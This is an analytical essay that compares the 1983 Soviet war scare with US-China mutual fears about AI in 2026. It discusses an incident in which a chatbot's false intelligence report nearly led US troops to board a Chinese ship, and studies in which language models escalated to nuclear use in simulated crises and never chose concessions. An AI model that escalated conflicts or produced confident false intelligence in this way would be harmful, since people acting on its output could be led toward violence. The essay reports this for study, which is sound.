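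Explaining the security dilemma to people does not seem to help much either. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider things that theorists expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, though the last is close to a direct lesson in security dilemma sensibility. However, a short prompt in a questionnaire is a weak intervention compared with the months Reagan spent thinking about the question.

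Perspective-taking has worked somewhat better when the choice is about cooperation rather than confrontation. The JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* summarises experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans considered whether their country should ratify a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. The researchers asked some of them to consider the Chinese or Indian leader's view first. Landau-Wells, who attributes the research to Casler and Groves, reports that the exercise encouraged cooperation only among people with particular partisan leanings.

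All these experiments measured what people wanted to do after taking another's perspective. Landau-Wells tested whether people understood that perspective correctly. In a survey of 839 Americans, half rated their own reasons for finding either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, scoring nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, and ten emotions. The other half tried to guess the answers of people who were worried about the issue. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from worried people. The study compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers, to show how accurate someone would be without trying.

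People who thought the issue was as dangerous as the worried group did were good at guessing why the group was worried. Guesses by people who did not think it dangerous fell within the plausible range no more often than chance. Their misses were closer than random ones, so they had evidently tried to understand the group's worry but started from a mistaken idea of it. Belonging to the same party did not explain the difference. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not improve the guesses, although some scholars had expected that understanding a person's feelings would help others understand that person's fears.

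Reagan's diary looks very much like a case of this. He saw that the Soviets were afraid even though he did not think the United States was dangerous, but he seems to have mistaken their fear of a first strike for a fear of conquest. The parallel is limited because Landau-Wells's respondents were judging fellow Americans on domestic issues, with nobody trying to deceive them. Guessing the fears of a secretive rival should be harder.

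Abbe concludes from this research that officials should seek out an adversary's view rather than imagine it, because imagining it when the sense of threat is already high can worsen security dilemma thinking. Officials should also test their assumptions against evidence and change their beliefs when it contradicts them. Abbe calls this "perspective seeking" and would support it with language training, study abroad and slower decisions, since time pressure and fatigue make people fall back on their first instincts.

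Reagan's behaviour in 1984 fits this advice surprisingly well. The White House prepared a question for Ambassador Hartman about whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States, and in June Reagan wanted to "explore this with them" in person. But asking a rival whether it is afraid has the same problem as the worked example. Chernenko would have said yes whether he was frightened or scheming, so his answer alone should not have changed anyone's mind. A meeting would have been useful only if it produced evidence that a schemer would find hard to fake, such as detailed and consistent answers about which American weapons worried him and what he would give up to be rid of them.

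Leaders who recognise a rival's fear still have to calm it, and they may overestimate how well they have done so. In three controlled experiments for *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), summarised on a University of Hong Kong page, Quek had some participants pay a cost to show their resolve. This impressed the other side less than those who paid had expected. The experiments were about threats, but if reassurance works in the same way, even a costly gesture from Reagan might have impressed Soviet leaders less than he expected, and his speech of January 1984 cost him very little.

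### From survey respondents to presidents

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. Many political scientists have doubted that experiments on ordinary people reveal much about leaders, because a survey respondent only reads a few sentences and answers, while a president has years of briefings, a staff and a reputation to protect, and may have to live with the result.

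In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found in 2018 that costly signals affected how the legislators judged an opponent's resolve. How credible they found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their political or military experience. Yarhi-Milo's earlier archival research had similarly found that Weinberger and Shultz drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet actions. The experiment also suggests that long service in government does not by itself make someone better at judging rivals.

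Foreign policy professionals can misjudge even their own compatriots. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how inward-looking the public was, mostly because they stereotyped ordinary voters rather than because they projected their own views onto them. Jervis's explanation relies on something like projection, in which leaders assume that others see what they see. If officials also rely on stereotypes, correcting projection alone will not be enough to prevent such misjudgments.

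Two other studies suggest that power and instinct make the problem worse. *The Damocles Delusion* uses experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American Cold War officials to argue that people who feel that their state is powerful see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, uses Reagan as one of its cases and argues that people acting on intuition tend to favour standing firm and hitting back, while careful thought makes them more open to diplomacy. Reagan's diary does not fit either argument neatly. He believed by early 1984 that America had recovered its strength, but that June he had "a gut feeling" that he should meet Chernenko and find out whether the Soviets were scared.

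Such exceptions are to be expected, because an experiment measures an average effect. If perspective-taking makes a thousand respondents slightly more hawkish on average, several hundred may still have become more conciliatory, and researchers cannot tell from the average how a particular president would respond. Random assignment lets them be fairly sure that the prompt caused the change, but they cannot reproduce fear of a nuclear war or the effect of thinking about a rival for months.

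In a case study, a historian can follow one leader's reasoning through real decisions, but cannot rerun 1983 without the film, the travellers or the exercise to test their effects. Yarhi-Milo's cases all involve democratic governments judging undemocratic ones, because the undemocratic governments' archives are not open enough. It is therefore unknown whether Andropov judged Reagan by vivid impressions and his KGB analysts judged him by counting.

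Leaders don't judge alone, which makes research on individuals harder to apply to them. Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more a discussion was dominated by hawks, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. Reagan believed that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack, but his main advisers doubted it, and the missile deployments and the Strategic Defense Initiative went ahead. His own views may fully explain that, but a president with the same belief and different advisers might have acted on it more.

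## Whether the American and Chinese governments could learn of each other's fears about AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments discussed AI each time. Either leader could fear that the other country will gain a decisive lead in AI and use it, or that the other country will attack to prevent his own from gaining one. The two fears reinforce each other. If leaders in Beijing thought that losing would leave them at America's mercy, they would have a reason to use force to stop America from winning, and leaders in Washington would then have a reason to expect an attack.

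### How a lead in AI could become a threat

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as a capable human, and superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond that. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead in AI could become decisive. In this scenario, one group automates AI research, and its lead grows as each generation of systems helps build a better one. Its country then uses the lead to interfere with rivals' AI development and to build economic, industrial and eventually military dominance.

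*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some analysts' worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would take away the rival's ability to retaliate, as Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II and the Strategic Defense Initiative might. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They add that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles. Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore study the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

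The fear of an attack to prevent a lead also has some basis. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, rather than preemptive, meant to forestall a blow the attacker thought was coming. In September 2026, a few weeks before Xi visited Washington, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the American government to study extreme ways of keeping China from reaching AGI first, including espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at another Washington organisation, called the idea of such strikes "the height of recklessness". Stokes served in the Obama White House but does not speak for the current government, and there is no sign that it has adopted the proposal. Still, Chinese analysts who follow American strategic debates have probably noticed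 it. They also know that data centres are plausible targets, since Iran bombed several of Amazon's in the Persian Gulf in March 2026.

### What each government shows of its fear

In 1983 Soviet officials complained loudly about the danger of war, and American analysts dismissed the complaints as propaganda. Chinese officials have said much less about being afraid. In their public statements on AI in the autumn of 2026, they emphasized cooperation and shared risks. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) is typical. American officials who want to know whether China fears the United States have to infer the answer from what Chinese experts think and what the government does.

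The clearest evidence of what Chinese experts fear comes from a study that predates today's AI systems. Researchers at CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese experts worried that American advances in AI could overwhelm China's air defences, make its command systems more vulnerable and cut the time it would have to respond to an imminent attack. They focused mainly on a few technologies, including an AI-enabled anti-ship missile and automated ways of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The worry about response time closely resembles the Soviet complaint about the Pershing II, and it shows that the reasoning behind a fear of a first strike already exists among Chinese specialists. But experts may fear things that their leaders do not. Surveys such as Bell and Quek's, which measured how threatened the American and Chinese publics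 felt, are also weak evidence of what anyone in the leadership believes.

Some Chinese actions are consistent with a real fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Chinese companies have also ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy under licence, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. The H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy from Nvidia, so forgoing it presumably slows Chinese developers for now. A government might accept that delay because it feared an American cut-off in a crisis, because it wanted a domestic chip industry, or for both reasons. The evidence should therefore change an American official's estimate of China's fear only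 slightly.

American fears are much easier to find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. Beijing can learn of these fears from public statements, without a defector, but it has to judge whether they are sincere or an excuse for holding China back. American analysts had to make much the same judgment about Soviet complaints in 1984.

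### How each side explains the other's interest in talks

Officials and commentators on each side have taken the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. In an interview during the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026). That summer, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026).

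Neither explanation leaves much room for the possibility that the other government is worried about its own safety. The Chinese commentators did think Washington was afraid, but of losing a competition, and they concluded that more American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. When Reagan decided that the Soviets were afraid, he thought someone should calm them. Noticing a rival's fear does not necessarily lead a government to offer reassurance, and the experiments on perspective-taking are another reason to expect that it often won't.

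Americans have also read Chinese diplomatic language as tactical. At the May summit Xi proposed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the White House repeated in a fact sheet two days after the visit. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. To analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Xi's emphasis on it appeared aimed at extending the trade truce and "buying more time and strategic space for China" (CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026)). They may well be right, and a government that felt threatened would also want time. A centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai was more hopeful, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" ten days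 after the summit (Fudan University 2026).

### Private reports that contradict the official view

Reagan had travellers' accounts of anxiety in Moscow before he wrote about Soviet fear, though most of his analysts thought the fear was staged. An American president might learn from a comparable report today that Chinese leaders seriously expect the United States to use AI to disarm or blackmail them, and are not just stalling. No such report is public, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because historians read McFarlane's memorandum about the travellers only decades after he wrote it.

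Many people could carry such a report, including scientists, executives and academics who know officials in both capitals. Some of the most useful may be travelling less if China's advice to its AI leaders is still in force. The spying allegations about the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless", could also make Americans suspicious of anyone who comes home with a sympathetic account of Chinese fears. Unofficial meetings continue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a discussion among experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October. But people at a public event know that both governments may read what they say, so it is a poor place to learn what ministers privately fear.

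This condition therefore holds less well than it did in 1983, at least on the public evidence. It could change with one well-placed source.

### A leader already troubled by the danger

Reagan had dreaded nuclear war for years, which probably made him more inclined to care about Soviet fears. Trump's concern about AI is newer and less steady. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

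Trump's statements that autumn are about the danger of the technology. A president can believe that AI might escape human control without knowing that Chinese leaders fear an American attack. He could even conclude that the danger makes it more urgent to win, so that the most careful country builds the most powerful systems. Reagan's dread of nuclear war was also separate from his belief that Soviet leaders were afraid. Trump's interest in guardrails may make him more willing to hear about Chinese fears, but somebody would still have to tell him.

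Xi's calls for safety and human control show what he wants people to think about AI, and possibly what he thinks himself, but they are not evidence that he believes Americans are frightened of China.

### Direct channels

Direct contact is far better now than in 1983, when Reagan had yet to meet a senior Soviet leader as president. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, received Xi in Washington in September and met him again in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting is expected in Miami in December. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year. If Yarhi-Milo is right that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions, these meetings could change what Trump and Xi believe about each other faster than any intelligence estimate could, though not necessarily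 for the better.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides also held their first dialogue on AI that month, within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). By 26 September both governments had announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter at least as much as the AI measures (Hürriyet Daily News, *China and US agree to continue key trade talks*).

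The American and Chinese announcements used different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". The difference is harmless here, but it appeared in the announcements of a dialogue that is supposed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in Bessent's words. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

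The alert channel could be very useful in some emergencies. Suppose an American company lost control of a model that then broke into Chinese power stations. Without a warning, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt call admitting the accident could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. But the two governments have not said publicly which incidents would require a call. As of 17 November, they had also not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

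A line for reporting accidents is also a poor way to find out what a rival fears. Washington and Moscow had had a hotline since 1963, and there is no sign that either used it over Able Archer. Even Shultz's private talk with the Soviet ambassador that November apparently included no reassurance, and the American and Chinese governments could likewise fail to reassure each other. Stanciuc notes that the September talks on the alert system excluded controls on chip exports, the American measure that most directly affects China's chances of keeping up. A Chinese official who wanted to explain why American policy looked threatening would have had to start with those controls.

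### Costly signals

In 1983 the Soviet alert was visible, at least to an intelligence service, and took enough resources to be worth interpreting. AI offers fewer such signs. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not the purpose of the model being trained inside it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an American project could follow Chinese progress through the electricity that data centres use, the smuggling of chips, and lists of important researchers and organisations. These would help to estimate what China can do, but would reveal little about whether its leaders are afraid, because a government would build data centres whether it was confident or frightened.

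Two Chinese ministries may have signaled real fear of AI when they proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's list of controlled exports. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports their explanation that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly. Export controls cost a country's own companies some foreign business, so they are better evidence of fear than a speech about safety. But the ministries might also have wanted to retaliate against American controls or protect Chinese inventions, and an observer in Washington would have trouble telling these motives apart.

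The most visible costly step either government took that autumn was American, and it gave China more reason to worry. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. American companies lose sales under such rules, so Beijing has good reason to think that Washington means them. Trump and Xi exchanged warm words at the summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. A Chinese planner who discounted such gestures and looked at access to chips would still have come away more worried than before, much as a Soviet planner could have ignored Reagan's January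 1984 speech and counted the Pershing II missiles.

### Reassurance that costs little

The most concrete reassurance so far concerns weapons. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always take part in such decisions. Both sides give up little by agreeing to this, since neither president is likely to want a machine to start a war, but the agreement does address a real danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation, known as the "dead hand", and they suggest that automation might tempt weaker nuclear powers that feel they are losing ground.

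But the promise would not calm someone who fears a rival's decisive lead. A government could keep a human in charge of every military decision and still use superior AI to disarm or coerce its rival. Bessent seemed to accept this when he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he insisted that American companies must stay ahead.

Reagan's message in November 1983 was that nobody in Washington meant to attack. The nearest equivalent now would be a statement that the United States will not use AI to disable China's nuclear forces and will not bomb its data centres, with a matching statement from Beijing. The two governments would give up little by making these statements. The short passages on AI that they published in September contain nothing like them.

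### A fear that is partly accurate

The comparison with 1983 is weakest on intentions. Washington was not planning a first strike on the Soviet Union, so Americans could truthfully deny it, and the only difficulty was getting Moscow to believe them. American leaders now openly say they mean to win in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an official commission's advice in 2024 that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

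American officials have apparently been just as frank in private. A January 2025 Axios column, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reported that officials of the departing Biden administration had calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting ahead in AI. A well-placed Soviet spy in 1983 could have found that American leaders' private intentions were less alarming than Moscow supposed, but a Chinese spy might find that American officials say the same things about AI in private as in public.

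What Beijing might fear is not one thing, though, and words would do more for some fears than for others.

| What Beijing might fear | What the public evidence supports | What a promise could do |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wants to stay ahead in AI | American officials say so repeatedly | Nothing, since a denial would be false |
| It would use a decisive lead to coerce or disarm China | No stated policy, but influential Americans have written of a decisive military advantage | Help a little, though Beijing could not check it and a later president could drop it |
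| It would attack Chinese data centres to keep its lead | Stokes has urged the government to study strikes, with no sign that it agreed | Help more, because it could be true and would cost little |

The second fear is the hardest to relieve. An American president might sincerely promise not to exploit a decisive lead, but once the United States had one, nothing would force that president or the next to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a Chinese planner has to think about who will hold the lead after that.

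The contrast with 1983 is also less sharp than it first appears. Andropov had some basis for fearing that the Americans would use their superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, since the policy paper on Shultz's breakfast table called military superiority desirable. Reagan could truthfully deny planning a first strike, but he could not so easily have denied wanting to negotiate from strength. Chinese fear of a decisive American lead in AI is closer to Andropov's fear of checkmate than to the fear of a surprise attack, and Reagan never really answered the fear of checkmate either.

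"Winning" is also vague. It can mean selling the most AI services, having the best models or dominating every rival, and an American politician who uses the word may be thinking mainly of jobs and exports. Officials could relieve some Chinese fear without giving up their competitive aims by saying which of these they mean. But they would have to rule out the most threatening one, and few politicians gain votes by publicly limiting their aims.

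### Whether there is a race

Some writers think the contest is exaggerated. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the story of an American and Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. On this view, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and many of the people who tell it profit from the investment and light regulation it helps justify. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

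Other evidence partly supports this. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of a race very seriously, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

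If the sceptics are right, the roles of 1983 are partly reversed. The Americans would be overestimating how determined and dangerous their rival is, and Chinese leaders would need to notice this fear and correct it. Their task would be easier than the Americans' in one respect, because a Chinese statement that Beijing is not racing for dominance could be true. American officials might still dismiss it, as they dismissed Soviet complaints, partly because the Bank of China reportedly plans to invest a trillion yuan in AI.

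But a government can fear a rival's lead without racing to catch up, so doubts about the race do not rule out the fears. The sceptics' claim that Chinese people do not describe AI as a race also looks weaker by the summer of 2026, when state media and commentators were discussing who had the upper hand. Believing in a race can also help create one. If Washington restricts chips because it believes in a race, Beijing has more reason to build its own and to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and Americans can then cite the result as proof that they were right.

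### How long it takes to learn of a rival's fear

One week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were afraid. It took far longer to find out how accurate this was. With AI, technology could advance much further during such a delay. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down, the world will likely see "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade", or an average of ten years of ordinary progress every year.

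| What happened after the exercise | Delay | Ordinary progress in that time, at ten times the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan called the Soviets paranoid in his diary | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| American intelligence learned the extent of the air alert | About 2 weeks | Nearly 5 months |
| The agencies agreed on their first estimate | About 6 months | 5 years |
| Gordievsky's full report circulated in Washington | About 2 years | Nearly 20 years |
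| The PFIAB finished its review | More than 6 years | More than 60 years |

The last column is only an illustration. Progress might start slowly and then accelerate, which would make early delays matter less than the table suggests and later delays matter more. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues also argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow progress. Expert forecasts of when AI will match humans vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened considerably since then, and Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

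Even without an explosion of AI progress, the delays of the 1980s look long for reports about AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put the American lead over China at a matter of months in 2026. A report that took two years to reach the president would describe Chinese fears about systems that both countries had since replaced. The late reports of the 1980s were still useful because the weapons changed slowly. Many of the missiles that frightened Moscow in 1983 were still in place when Gordievsky's full account arrived. But some fears outlast the technology that provokes them. Soviet leaders' fear of surprise attack went back to 1941, and a Chinese fear of coercion could survive many generations of AI models, so an old report about it might still be worth reading.

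The quickest step in 1983 relied on Reagan's hunch, and the attempts to check it were slow. Officials who want to learn of a rival's fears about AI before the technology changes may have to act on evidence more like what Reagan had in November 1983 than what the board had in 1990. That makes regular conversation more valuable, because officials could at least ask about those fears. Diplomacy has moved fairly quickly by Cold War standards. Bessent described talks about guardrails in May 2026, and the two governments announced their dialogue and alert channel in September. In his speech of 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the next talks to cover the testing of advanced models and human control over them, but did not list the two countries' fears of each other among the subjects.

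## AI systems as readers of a rival's intentions

AI can read intelligence far faster than people can, so it might shorten delays like the years it took Western governments to understand the war scare, but it can also spread mistakes faster. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, a chatbot's error about a cargo led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. Although the error didn't concern anyone's fears, it happened in a government at war, while most of the other evidence on how AI reads a rival comes from games and tests.

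### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the material on board, and nobody caught the mistake before the report went out (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

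The military quickly made plans to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two sources told CNN that armed troops were planning to board, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation once they learned that the claim came from the chatbot.

Accounts differ on how they learned that AI had generated the report. The Jerusalem Post reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command discovered it, while Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at the same command generated the report. There may have been two analysts or only one. This matters because a second analyst checking a colleague's claim would be a safeguard the military could build on, whereas an analyst having second thoughts about their own report would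 be luck.

The whole story rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Later articles retell CNN's account without confirming it, much as later histories of Able Archer repeated Gordievsky. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN also did not specify where the ship was going, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The much-repeated line that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting, but it might also have led only to embarrassment for the boarding party and a Chinese protest.

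In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. A memo announcing it promised to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". If each of them asked one question a week, and one answer in a million were as badly wrong as this one, there would be three such errors every week. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

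Biddle complains that people preoccupied with rogue AI ignored the incident, in which a chatbot gave a wrong answer and people believed it. He has a point, since none of this required an AI system with bad intentions.

### Comparison with RYaN

The KGB's RYaN project, which looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack, resembles this use of AI in some ways. Both involve inferring hostile intent from scattered signs, which for RYaN included blood drives and crowded car parks. The chatbot identified some material, and its users presumably added the claim that a Chinese ship near a war zone was carrying parts for a bomb.

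What intelligence officers and AI systems report also depends on what they are asked to look for. Moscow asked its officers for signs of an attack but not for signs of peaceful intentions, so their reports were much more likely to raise alarm than to lower it. An analyst who asked a chatbot only for evidence that China was helping an enemy would invite the same one-sided search.

People who use AI systems may pass on claims they doubt, as KGB officers did under orders. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, which found that chatbot users spend less and less time checking answers and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Two analysts in different agencies who had asked the same model could also seem to confirm each other, as two KGB stations could.

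The two cases involve different kinds of mistake. A KGB officer could be right that the lights were on late at a ministry but wrong about what this meant, whereas the chatbot got the basic fact wrong. An error like the chatbot's is easier to correct, because someone can open a crate and look inside. No one can check a foreign leader's beliefs that way, so if a chatbot wrongly reported that Chinese leaders felt perfectly safe, American officials might never discover the error.

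The two also differ in speed and openness. KGB stations reported every two weeks, and nobody has shown that a RYaN report led Soviet forces to move. The report on the ship apparently led to aircraft taking off. The KGB wrote down the signs it looked for, so historians can read the list and point out the foolish ones. A language model has no such list to inspect, and it may weigh different things each time someone asks.

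The false missile warning of November 1979 is in some ways a closer parallel to AI than RYaN is, because a machine produced the false information. According to Lewis, an underlying worry in Dobbs's history of 1983 is that AI will make crises harder to control, just as computerisation in the 1970s led to a series of false alarms. Other warning systems exposed the 1979 error within minutes, but officials judging a rival's intentions rarely have a second source to check their judgment against.

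### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly tested how language models act in a crisis, which is easier to measure than how well they understand a rival. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation in which five models played eight countries through a two-week crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis as it went on.

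In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own intended move, and then chose its actual move from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

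At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, all but one in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Play escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the game's random accidents raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options for concessions, even when losing badly.

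The game's rules partly explain these alarming rates. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Deadlines made the escalation worse. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The results cover only three models playing one particular game, and developers have since released newer versions.

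Rates were much lower in a test without a score to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios. They asked each model every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Payne counted a whole game as nuclear if either side used a nuclear weapon even once in up to forty turns.

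The models' answers were unstable, which is the more troubling result for intelligence work. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. An official who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country making the decision, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea. That might reflect sound strategic judgment or a stereotype, and the study's results cannot show which.

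### How well the models read their opponents

Payne's study comes closest to testing whether a model can understand a rival. He scored how well the models forecast their opponents' actions, but not how well they inferred what their opponents believed. The models wrote about those beliefs at length, and Payne found many of their assessments perceptive, though this was his own judgment from reading the transcripts.

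The forecast scores use a scale that gives each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models were not shown these values.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | General tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | Little bias either way |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | Expected too much restraint |
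| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | Expected too much aggression |

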